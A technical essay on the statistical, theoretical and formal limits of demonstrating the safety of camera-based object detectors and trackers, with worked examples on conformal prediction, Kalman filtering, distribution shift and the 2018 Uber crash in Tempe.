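A more detailed requirement takes many more images to test. The pedestrian crossing specification had 36 separate recall figures, and testing each to Pai's tolerance would take about 950,000 images. Comparing detectors also takes more images. If a team tests 100 candidates on the same images and keeps the best, the winner's score is probably partly luck, so the bound has to hold for all 100 at once. This replaces the 2 in the logarithm with 200 and raises the requirement for a single figure to about 42,400 images. The bound covers only candidates fixed in advance, so the guarantee no longer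 applies if the team studies the errors, retrains and tests again on the same images.

A bigger problem is that consecutive video images are nearly alike, so they are not independent samples. The cautious approach is to count each encounter with a sign as one sample. Pai's figure of 26,393 images then becomes 26,393 encounters, or about 13,200 flights at two signs per flight.

If each approach counts as one sample, the 55,521 images of an aircraft approaching Archerfield Airport are only 15 samples. Even if a detector found the aircraft in time on all 15 approaches, its true failure rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

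### Showing that a failure is rare

That 18% comes from a simple calculation. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of such a result is roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the rule of three. It slightly overstates the limit for small samples, giving 20% for 15 trials. The table applies it to several objectives, assuming each trial is one hour of operation.

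| Highest acceptable failure probability | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 1.7 years | 15 hours |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure makes the test more than half as long again, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

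Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about ordinary software. They considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed $10^{-9}$. At that limit, one copy would run for over a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. If the system takes ten inputs per second and any wrong output counts as a failure, the acceptable failure probability per input is about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. A detector that misses one image in ten has a failure probability more than ten trillion times higher, so designers cannot let a single missed image cause an accident.

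Fixing errors as they appear doesn't make the test practical, because the frequent bugs show up early and the rare ones that remain each take far longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rates of six programs as programmers removed bugs. One program would have reached the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years of running time.

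Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ failure-free hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion such hours, or begin with a strong belief that the system is that reliable.

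Requiring a failure rate as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

Developers of conventional software can partly avoid this problem. Littlewood and Strigini's later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), argues that good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults, and therefore a failure rate of zero. This argument doesn't work for a learned detector, which is known to get some images wrong. A programmer who corrects one line can also argue that the rest of the code is unchanged, but retraining a detector can change every weight, so the count of failure-free hours arguably has to start again.

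Littlewood and Strigini also object when readers attribute a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but then the main doubt is whether the test equipment is correct and can detect a wrong answer. For a detector, the simulated images may also not resemble real ones.

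IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at the standard's most demanding level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. But another part of the standard recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Demonstrating it by counting miles driven is difficult for the same statistical reason.

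### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory gives a bound that needs no separate test set. The bound is the detector's error on its training images plus a term for the generalisation gap, the difference between the error in training and the error in use.

The simplest version extends the calculation for 100 candidate detectors. Training in effect chooses one network from all those with the same layout. Suppose a small detector has 7 million weights, each stored as an 8-bit number. There are then $256^{7{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of them satisfies

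$$R \le R_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{7{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 256 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent training images. With a million images, the square root is about 4.4. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless. Bringing the term down to Pai's tolerance of 0.012 would take about 135 billion images.

The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every network in the set, including those that have memorised the training images and fail on all others. Training seldom produces such a network if the data are good, but nobody can yet describe precisely which networks it does produce. Researchers have therefore replaced the number of weights in the bound with other quantities, such as the size of the weights.

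*Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds that don't grow with the number of surplus weights. They depend on the size of the weights and on how far apart the inputs in the training and test sets lie. For camera images, this distance is a poor measure of how similar two scenes are. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves three pixels to the left against a white wall, the picture shows the same scene, but many pixel values change by more than half their range. A bound based on such distances may therefore stay large even when the training set contains a nearly identical scene.

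The European aviation regulator, EASA, managed a two-year study of whether the known bounds are usable, called the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP). A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French measurement institute LNE and the software company Numalis reviewed the bounds and tried methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, inspection of aircraft for damage, and a collision-avoidance system for drones. The conclusions in EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* are the consortium's, not the agency's, though EASA (2024) expected them to support its rulemaking on AI.

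The consortium lists misunderstanding generalisation bounds as one of the pitfalls. Some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who used one to choose between two networks would tend to pick the one that generalises worse. This is more serious than a loose bound, which might still rank two detectors correctly.

The consortium also examined whether developers can show that their data are complete and representative, as every statistical bound assumes. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties and found no tool that isolates even some of them. The available methods helped structure an assessment but still needed careful expert analysis. Whether a test set is complete and representative therefore remains largely a matter of judgement, even though the number of images is easy to calculate.

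In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) also say that generalisation bounds for neural networks are often too loose for industrial use, and that object detection lacks a theoretical framework for such bounds. They use conformal prediction instead.

### Enlarging the boxes

Conformal prediction widens a network's output, without changing the network, until it is correct at a chosen rate. For a detector, this means adding a margin to each box so that it contains the whole object. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) tried this on French railway signals in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, using 3,414 images they took from videos of 41 lines.

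The method needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled images that played no part in training. For each detected signal, the engineer finds the side on which the true box sticks out furthest beyond the predicted box:

$$s = \max\left(\hat x_{\min} - x_{\min},\; \hat y_{\min} - y_{\min},\; x_{\max} - \hat x_{\max},\; y_{\max} - \hat y_{\max}\right)$$

Hats mark the detector's coordinates. A score $s$ of 4 means a margin of 4 pixels on every side would just cover the signal. The engineer sorts the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of failures. With 99 calibration signals and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 6 pixels, every future box grows by 6 pixels on each side.

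If the next signal comes from the same source as the 99 calibration signals, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This holds however the network works, as long as the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration and future examples would not change their joint probability.

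A margin can also be a percentage of the box's size. The choice depends on how the box will be used, because a fixed margin is large relative to the box around a distant object, while a percentage margin adds many pixels to the box around a close one. For an aircraft 10 pixels wide, a fixed margin of 6 pixels on each side produces a box 22 pixels wide. A system that estimated distance from that width would place the aircraft at less than half its true distance.

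*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) shows why margins are useful. Without a margin, only 10.6% of detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes, because a tight box usually cuts off at least one edge of the signal. Adding a fixed margin raised the share to 92.1%, and a percentage margin raised it to 89.4%, against a target of 90%.

These figures cover only the signals that the detector found, because a signal with no box has no score to use in the calibration. Andéol and colleagues also tested a stricter guarantee that counts missed signals. It requires that, on average over images, the enlarged boxes fail to cover no more than 10% of the signals in an image. The table gives the stretch each detector needed for a 10% failure rate, using fixed margins. Stretch is the square root of the growth in area, so a stretch of 3 means a box with nine times the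 area.

| Detector | Average precision | Stretch, detected signals only | Stretch, all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 0.23 | 1.35 | No margin is enough |
| DETR | 0.29 | 1.81 | No margin is enough |
| DiffusionDet | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on railway images | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, retrained on railway images | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 |

YOLOv5m had the lowest average precision and nearly the smallest margins, because it drew few boxes but placed them accurately. A reader who saw only those margins might choose it. When missed signals are counted, no margin is enough for this detector, because an image without any box has nothing to enlarge. After retraining, it could meet the target only with boxes about 170 times their original area. At that size, a box covers a missed signal mainly because it includes much of the image around a signal that the detector did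 find.

The dataset probably also makes the detectors look more accurate than they are. Andéol and colleagues selected the images by running an existing detector over the videos at a low confidence threshold, then labelled every visible signal in those images. A signal that the existing detector missed completely would enter the dataset only if something else in the same image triggered a detection.

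### What "90% coverage" leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of calibration images. With 99 calibration signals, about 6% of calibration sets would give margins that cover fewer than 85% of future signals. More calibration data reduces this variation.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over kinds of object. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that a margin computed from all classes together doesn't guarantee coverage for each class. For example, if 90% of objects are cars, whose boxes cover them 95% of the time, and 10% are pedestrians, whose boxes cover them 45% of the time, overall coverage is still 90%. Calibrating each class separately solves this in principle, but in use the system doesn't know the true class. It must first produce a set of likely classes, which has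 its own error rate, and then a margin large enough for all of them. The same problem arises with low sun, rain and every other condition that makes detection harder, and the data may have no labels for those conditions to calibrate on.

A guarantee for each image would be much more valuable than one that holds only on average, but a proof cited in the 2025 paper by Andéol and colleagues shows that such a guarantee is impossible without further assumptions.

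That paper extends the method to the whole output of a detector. The extended method sets the confidence threshold first, then the margin and the set of possible classes, and guarantees a joint error rate for position and class. The tests used 5,000 everyday photographs, half for calibration and half for evaluation. For a joint error rate of 10%, the best settings made boxes only about 6% larger in each direction and gave barely more than one class per object.

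However, those two results come from different settings. Both depend on how the software matches predicted boxes to real objects. Matching by position kept the boxes small but left an average of 44 possible classes for each object. Matching by class instead stretched the boxes fifteenfold, though the class sets were small. Combining the two methods stretched the boxes by a factor of 1.4 and left about nine possible classes. A planner could work with the slightly larger boxes, but nine possible classes might include both a pedestrian and a traffic light. These settings also used a confidence threshold low enough to leave about 26 boxes per image, and the guarantee does not limit false detections.

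Later work has adapted the margins to particular tasks. *TriCCOT* (2026), an onboard spacecraft system for recognising objects in space, corrects each edge of the box separately. The corrections can be negative, so they also remove a consistent bias, such as boxes that always sit too far to the left. Separate corrections waste less area than one margin for all sides, but engineers generally have to divide the permitted failures among the four edges to guarantee that the whole box covers the object.

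The error rates in all this work are far from a safety objective. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) used $\alpha = 0.3$, which allows three boxes in ten to cut off part of the runway. Conformal prediction does not require a theory of neural networks, but it needs much more data to guarantee much lower error rates. With $n$ calibration images, the guaranteed bound on missed objects cannot go below $1/(n+1)$. Reaching 2 in 10,000 takes at least 4,999 images, and then only if the enlarged boxes cover every object in all of them. Reaching $10^{-7}$ takes about ten million. In the railway study, Andéol and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to reach a sufficiently low risk on its own.

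It does seem well suited to the smaller job of estimating how far a vehicle's edge might extend beyond its bounding box. If a later stage needs that estimate, a calibrated margin is better than a guess and takes little computation.

### Proofs about small changes

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including those that nobody has tested. The usual property for a vision network concerns small changes to one image $x$:

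$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ at each pixel } i, \text{ the detector still finds the object}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 2 brightness levels out of 255, this rules out any failure in that picture from sensor noise that changes each pixel by at most 2 levels. The possible combinations of pixel changes are far too many to test one by one.

One way to prove such a property is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose one pixel has brightness 98 to 102 and another 88 to 92. A unit that subtracts the second from the first must give between 6 and 14. A second unit that does the same and adds 5 gives between 11 and 19. If the next layer subtracts the first unit's output from the second's, the result is always 5. But a method that tracks only the ranges gives a range of −3 to 13. If detection requires a positive result, the method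 can't prove that the result is positive, although it always is. This excess width builds up over many layers, and the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

Exact methods avoid the slack by splitting the problem into cases. Most networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on otherwise. Wherever a unit could do either, the proof has to cover both cases. Fifty such units give up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion, although good software rules out most of them early.

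Network size therefore limits which checks are practical. Exact checks are practical for networks with a few hundred units, the size of some networks that choose manoeuvres from a handful of numbers. Looser methods have worked on image classifiers with millions of weights, though usually only for changes of a few brightness levels. A detector is harder to check than a classifier of the same size. A colour tile of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 input values, and the property being checked has to account for thousands of candidate boxes and the software that removes duplicates. For robustness, EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) listed formal methods alongside empirical and statistical ones, which seems a fair view of their role.

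Faster tools would not solve the larger problem, which is that the proofs cover the wrong set of changed images. Moving a pedestrian in a dark coat by one pixel against a pale wall changes the pixels along the edge by perhaps 160 levels, so a proof for changes of 2 levels doesn't cover even this movement. Engineers can define some larger changes by formula, such as brightening the whole image or rotating it by a few degrees, and attempt proofs for those, but they have no formula for a different coat, a pushchair or a wet road.

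Proving that a detector finds every pedestrian would require a specification of what counts as a pedestrian in an image, and nobody has one. A program that could decide exactly which images contain a pedestrian would itself be a perfect detector. A proof could in principle cover every scene in a set defined by a simulator, but it would apply only to those artificial scenes. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software in 1993, arguing that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings rather than to the product in the real world.

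A team can still repeat the proof for each image in a test set and report that, for example, 95% of the images have no failure within 2 levels. This is useful, but the 95% is again an average over a sample, so bounding the true rate requires independent images and Hoeffding's inequality, as with any other error rate.

### When the conditions change

All four methods rely on the images that engineers have examined to represent those that the camera will deliver. Distribution shift, a difference between the two, makes the examined images less representative. It can have ordinary causes, such as a lens ageing, an airport replacing painted signs with illuminated ones, or an operator starting to fly in winter.

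| Method | What it guarantees | If the data contained no snow and the vehicle meets snow |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set statistics | The average error rate is close to the measured one | The measured rate describes only snow-free scenes |
| Generalisation theory | The average error rate is at most the training error plus a term, often larger than 1 | The bound no longer applies |
| Conformal prediction | A chosen share of boxes covers the object, on average | Coverage may fall without any sign of it in the boxes |
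| Formal verification | The output stays correct for all small changes to a given image | The proof is still valid, but for images that the camera no longer delivers |

A small shift can use up the whole allowance. Suppose the sign detector misses 10% of images in the tested conditions and 60% in snow. If snow makes up 5% of operation, the overall miss rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.125$$

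which is already above Pai's limit of 0.124. No number of extra snow-free images would have revealed this.

Pai suggests tying the safety objective to a period over which the inputs, and therefore the miss probability, should remain stable. This is sensible for gradual changes such as a wearing lens, if someone measures the inputs and repeats the test when the period ends. Pai also proposes dividing the permitted error between ordinary unseen inputs and abnormal ones. If abnormal inputs received 0.02 of the 0.124, the detector would have to keep its error on ordinary inputs to 0.104. The split usefully requires developers to state how many abnormal inputs they expect, but the number is still a guess for conditions that nobody has recorded.

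Unknown hazards are harder to account for because nobody has thought to look for them. Ecologists use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how many species they have yet to find. It estimates the chance that the next observation is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 recorded encounters by type of obstacle and 20 types appear only once. The chance that the next encounter brings a type missing from the records is then about 0.2%, ten times the failure rate that the taxiing system may have per sign. The detector may well handle most new types correctly. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide the types, and it assumes that future encounters come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

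### Whether the system needs a tight bound

The strongest counterargument is that the detector's error rate doesn't have to be tiny. In Pai's calculation, a miss probability of 0.1 per image leaves fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed, and an ordinary test can easily demonstrate that rate. For drones, the system could overlook about 18% of intruders and still meet a risk ratio of 0.30. Sixteen independent encounters without a failure would support the 18% figure at 95% confidence.

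Suppose, for example, that an aircraft meets non-cooperative traffic on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours. The detector fails to confirm the intruder in time in 1% of these encounters, and a second safeguard, such as a pilot looking out, fails in 10%. If the two fail independently, the probability of an unavoided collision course is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-1} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

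Testing the whole system directly would take 30 million failure-free hours, whereas testing its parts would take about 300 failure-free encounters for the detector and 30 for the second safeguard, plus traffic records to estimate how often encounters occur.

This is a good reply, but instead of a tight bound on the detector, it requires evidence that the errors don't coincide. Low sun, for example, may dazzle both the camera and the pilot. If the second safeguard fails in half of the encounters where the detector has failed, the true figure is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, five times too high, even though each part passes its separate test. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to redundant software, where engineers had assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

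Coincident errors are at least easier to measure than a rate of $10^{-7}$. At a 1% failure rate, about 3,000 encounters would produce 30 detector failures, enough to tell whether the second safeguard fails in closer to a tenth or a half of those cases. The 3,000 encounters would have to include low sun, haze and cluttered backgrounds in proportion to how often they occur, so engineers would need less data but would have to choose it just as carefully.

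## Tracking objects from one image to the next

A detection gives an object's position in one image. To predict a collision, the decision stage also needs the object's velocity, which the tracker estimates by matching detections of the same object across successive images. Tracking also lets the system keep following an object when the detector occasionally misses it, but it adds its own errors.

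### The life of a track

Cima and colleagues describe the tracker as a state machine, a program that moves each track between a few states according to fixed rules. The tracker performs five operations.

| Operation | What the tracker does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Opens a tentative track for a detection that fits no existing track | A smudge on the lens starts a track |
| Associate | Assigns a new detection to an existing track | Two aircraft that cross in the image swap tracks |
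| Confirm | Promotes a tentative track and starts to output it | Confirmation comes too late to act on |
| Extrapolate | Continues a track along its expected path when there is no detection | The track goes straight on while the aircraft turns |
| Delete | Drops a track that detections no longer support | The object is still there and needs a new track |

Each object should have exactly one track while it is in view. The tracker extrapolates when the network runs more slowly than the required output rate, and it labels each output as measured or extrapolated.

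Association is the step most likely to go wrong. A common method compares each track's predicted position with each new box and picks the set of pairs that fits best overall. The usual measure of fit is how much the boxes overlap. This works badly for distant aircraft, because a box a few pixels wide may not overlap the previous one at all. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) describes a camera system for drones that avoids this problem. Its network compares two successive images and estimates how far each object has moved between them. The tracker then looks for an existing track at the earlier position.

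The system first has to remove the effect of its own aircraft's motion. With the camera in the earlier pixel calculation, a one-degree turn shifts the whole picture by about 38 pixels. If the aircraft turns at three degrees per second and takes six images per second, the picture shifts by 19 pixels from one image to the next. An intruder 2 kilometres away has a wingspan of only 11 pixels, so without correction its boxes in successive images would not touch.

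Small errors in this correction matter too, because an intruder on a collision course should hardly move in the corrected image. An error of 0.1 degrees per second makes an intruder 2 kilometres away appear to drift sideways at 3.5 metres per second. Ordinary software can calculate the correction from motion sensor readings. AirTrack uses another neural network, which aligns successive images using the texture of the ground because the sky has so little texture. There would presumably be less texture to use over calm water.

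### A Kalman filter in numbers

Most trackers estimate an object's position and velocity with a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object will be and then corrects the prediction with the next detection. The filter also calculates each estimate's variance, which is the square of its typical error.

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing a road. The filter estimates that the pedestrian is 2.0 metres from the kerb, with a variance of 0.10, and walking at 1.0 metre per second, with a variance of 1.0. The errors in the two estimates are unrelated at this point.

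In the predict step, half a second passes and the expected position becomes 2.5 metres. The uncertain speed makes the position less certain, so its variance grows to

$$0.10 + 0.5^2 \times 1.0 = 0.35$$

The filter also adds process noise to allow for changes in the pedestrian's movement. Here it adds 0.04 to the velocity variance, making it 1.04.

In the update step, the detector measures 2.8 metres. Engineers have set the variance of its measurements to 0.15. The filter moves its estimate toward the measurement by a fraction called the gain:

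$$K = \frac{0.35}{0.35 + 0.15} = 0.7$$

The new position is 2.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.71 metres. A pedestrian who is further along than expected is probably also walking faster, so the filter corrects the speed as well. The errors in predicted position and speed have a covariance of 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. Dividing this by the same total of 0.5 gives a gain of 1.0 for the speed, so the estimated speed rises by 1.0 × 0.3 to 1.3 metres per second. The position variance falls to 0.105 and the speed variance to 0.54.

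None of these variances depends on the measured 2.8 metres. A measurement of 3.4 metres would have changed the estimated position and speed, but not the variances. The filter calculates its uncertainty from the numbers that engineers gave it, so if those numbers are wrong, nothing in the calculation reveals it.

### How learned detectors break the filter's assumptions

Cima and colleagues state that a Kalman filter requires the network's errors to average zero, have a known variance, and be uncorrelated from one image to the next. The errors do not have to follow a bell curve, because the Kalman filter remains the best linear estimator without that condition.

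Statistical guarantees for a network limit the average size of its errors but do little to constrain their direction. Suppose an intruder approaches at 100 metres per second, and the network underestimates its distance by 15% at 1,500 metres but gets it right at 1,000 metres. The measured distance falls from 1,275 to 1,000 metres in five seconds, so the intruder appears to close at 55 metres per second. At 1,000 metres the track then shows 18 seconds to collision, when only 10 remain. Every measurement in this example could stay within the 15% range error that, according to Ghosh and colleagues, ASTM's 2020 standard for drones allowed.

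Cima and colleagues recommend correcting the training data when a network makes systematic errors like this. If that fails, engineers should find the conditions in which the errors occur and deal with those conditions separately. Either way, they can test statistically whether the remaining errors average zero.

The variance is also hard to know. A detector's confidence value concerns the object's class, and *UTrack* (2024) points out that even a well-calibrated one gives no variance for the position of the box. *UTrack* estimates this variance from the spread of the overlapping boxes that a detector produces for each object before software removes the duplicates. This is better than using one fixed number for every detection, but the overlapping boxes come from the same network and may all be wrong in the same way. *Incorporating Data Uncertainty in Object Tracking Algorithms* (Muthali,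 Laine and Tomlin, 2021) argues that the main source of error is input that differs from the training data, which the usual noise and miss rates do not represent.

Independence between images is probably the least realistic assumption. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which changing a single pixel might correct, from errors in conditions where training data were scarce or the task is inherently hard. Isolated errors largely cancel out over several images, but the others persist as long as the conditions do.

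For example, a van partly hides a parked truck 10 metres long. The detector first draws a box around the 4 metres visible at one end, and a second later around the whole truck. The centre of the box has moved 3 metres, so the tracker estimates the parked truck's speed at about 3 metres per second.

Taking more images does not solve this. Suppose each measured position has a typical error of 0.4 metres. If the errors were independent, one second of tracking at ten images per second would give the velocity to within about 0.38 metres per second, and thirty images per second would give it to within 0.24. But if the error drifts steadily over that second from 0.4 metres too far left to 0.4 metres too far right, the velocity is wrong by 0.8 metres per second at either rate, and a calculation that assumes independent errors still gives a smaller uncertainty at the faster rate.

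Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, tested whether road trackers calculate their uncertainty correctly. They compared each tracker's errors with its own variances across nine quantities, including position, size and velocity, and combined the results into one measure that averages 9 if the variances are right. None of the trackers passed the test. The best averaged 20.4, so its errors were about 1.5 times as large as it calculated, and about 25% of its estimates fell outside a limit that only 5% should exceed.

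That tracker took its measurement variances from the detector's actual errors. Osterburg and colleagues also tested a version with all the variances tuned to maximise AMOTA, a tracking score out of 100 that counts missed objects, false tracks and switched identities. The score rose from 73.5 to 73.8, but the consistency measure rose to 2,092, which means the errors were about 15 times as large as the tracker calculated. Its uncertainty estimates were therefore no longer usable. These results come from the same scenes used for tuning, so the calculated errors could be even less accurate on new roads.

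### Quick confirmation or few false tracks

For taxiing signs, the 6-of-12 rule balanced missed signs against false alerts. With a moving intruder, a strict rule also reduces warning time. Suppose a detector processes six images per second and has a 60% chance of finding a faint intruder in each image, independent of the others. It also makes a false detection at a random spot in one of every ten images. Ten times an hour, something such as the edge of a cloud causes false detections in half the images for two seconds. The table shows the effect of requiring several detections in a row, for an aircraft that climbs 25 feet per second.

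| Detections in a row | Average time to confirm the intruder | Climb lost | False tracks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 s | 7 ft | About 2,170 |
| 2 | 0.7 s | 19 ft | 9 |
| 3 | 1.5 s | 38 ft | 6 |
| 5 | 4.9 s | 124 ft | 1.4 |

Requiring a second detection removes nearly all the random false tracks, because two random errors rarely land in the same place. *Track Boosting and Synthetic Data Aided Drone Detection* (2021) reports the same effect with real video. Requiring five detections instead of three takes another 3.4 seconds and removes only four or five false tracks an hour, all caused by things the detector repeatedly misidentifies.

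A separate check on each detection may remove false detections with less loss of recall. AirTrack checks each detection with a second, smaller network trained on the detector's mistakes. In tests, this cut false detections from 0.0111 to 0.0018 per image, while recall fell only from 0.478 to 0.463. At ten images per second, 0.0018 per image is still about 65 false detections an hour.

Choosing when to delete a track involves a similar trade-off. If the tracker drops a track after five misses in a row, it will lose the faint intruder about once every 27 seconds on average and have to confirm it again. Allowing more misses avoids this, but the tracker then extrapolates for longer, and an intruder that has turned may be far from its predicted position.

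### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The system reported no sensor failures. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

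| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
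| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but if it had consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her speed that she would cross. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the system predicted that she would stay where she was, although she had been crossing the road in view of the sensors for three seconds.

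The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 mph, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. By then the system had been detecting her for more than three seconds, which should have been long enough to measure a steady walk across the road.

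The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to let the system check the hazard or the operator take over, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and phone records showed that a television programme was streaming on her phone. After the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. It was designed not to brake hard merely to reduce the impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

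Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the tracking change, because Uber ran the test itself, on a single event it already knew about, and the software included other changes. Since the new software recognised her as a pedestrian, the test doesn't show what would happen if the class kept changing.

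Detectors often misclassify unusual objects, so a tracker has to work when the class is wrong. Several requirements would have addressed the failure in Tempe:

- A change of class must not erase an object's past positions or its velocity.
- If an unidentified object is moving, the predicted path must continue that movement.
- The predictions must include a path that follows the measured velocity, even if objects of that class do not usually go that way.

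Engineers can test all three by replaying recordings with the class labels changed at random. The tracked velocities should stay nearly the same, and every moving object should still have a predicted path that follows its movement.

Objects from classes missing from the training data are still difficult to track. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, *NOVA* (2026) raised the AMOTA score for these classes from 2.2 to 22.4, but trackers score above 70 on familiar classes.

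### Requirements that a test can check

The table gives possible requirements for a car in town, again with illustrative limits.

| Property | Measurement | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a confirmed track | From the first image that shows at least a quarter of the object | 0.5 s in 99% of encounters |
| Continuity | Longest gap in a confirmed track | 0.3 s |
| Identity switches | Encounters in which an object's track changes identity | 1 in 1,000 |
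| Velocity error | Difference from the true velocity, one second after confirmation and after each change of speed | 0.3 m/s across the road, 1 m/s along it |
| Uncertainty | Share of true positions and velocities inside the calculated 95% range | At least 95% in each declared condition |

Velocity error needs its own limit because the usual tracking scores barely reflect it. An error of 1.25 metres per second can make a walking pedestrian look stationary. In the comparison by Osterburg and colleagues, the tracker Poly-MOT had an average velocity error of that size, nearly five times that of their own tracker, yet its AMOTA score was only 0.7 points lower.

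The limit should also apply just after a change of speed. *aUToTrack* (2019), which describes a system for a student self-driving competition, reports that the system's estimates of pedestrians' positions and velocities overshot and lagged somewhat behind the true values. A filter that assumes constant velocity tends to lag like this when someone steps off a kerb. Raising the process noise shortens the lag but makes the velocity estimate noisier.

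A tracker could meet the uncertainty requirement by giving every object a very wide range, which would make the car brake for almost everything. The requirement must therefore also limit how wide the range can be.

### Results in the air and on the road

AirTrack shows how hard some of these properties are to demonstrate. Ghosh and colleagues trained it on a large Amazon dataset of recorded flights. They tested it on held-out recordings, on a Cessna in ordinary traffic, and on a drone flying toward a helicopter at a different altitude. It tracked 96% of aircraft continuously for at least three seconds before they came within 2,000 feet. It switched identities 0.0009 times per image, or about once every two minutes at ten images per second.

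Ghosh and colleagues concluded that AirTrack met ASTM's requirements for two types of drone, because the probability of a track stayed above 95% out to 700 metres. The standard gave no method for calculating this probability, so they used recall. This is generous, because a recall of 95% could mean a brief gap in every track, or no track at all for one aircraft in twenty. One of the two drone types also needed a range of 703 metres.

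The other criterion was the error in how fast the intruder's direction appeared to change. It averaged 0.85 degrees per second, against a limit of 0.9. At 700 metres, 0.85 degrees per second is a sideways speed of about 10 metres per second. If the intruder is closing at 50 metres per second, 14 seconds remain, and an error that lasted the whole time would make a direct collision course look like a miss of about 480 feet, nearly the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision.

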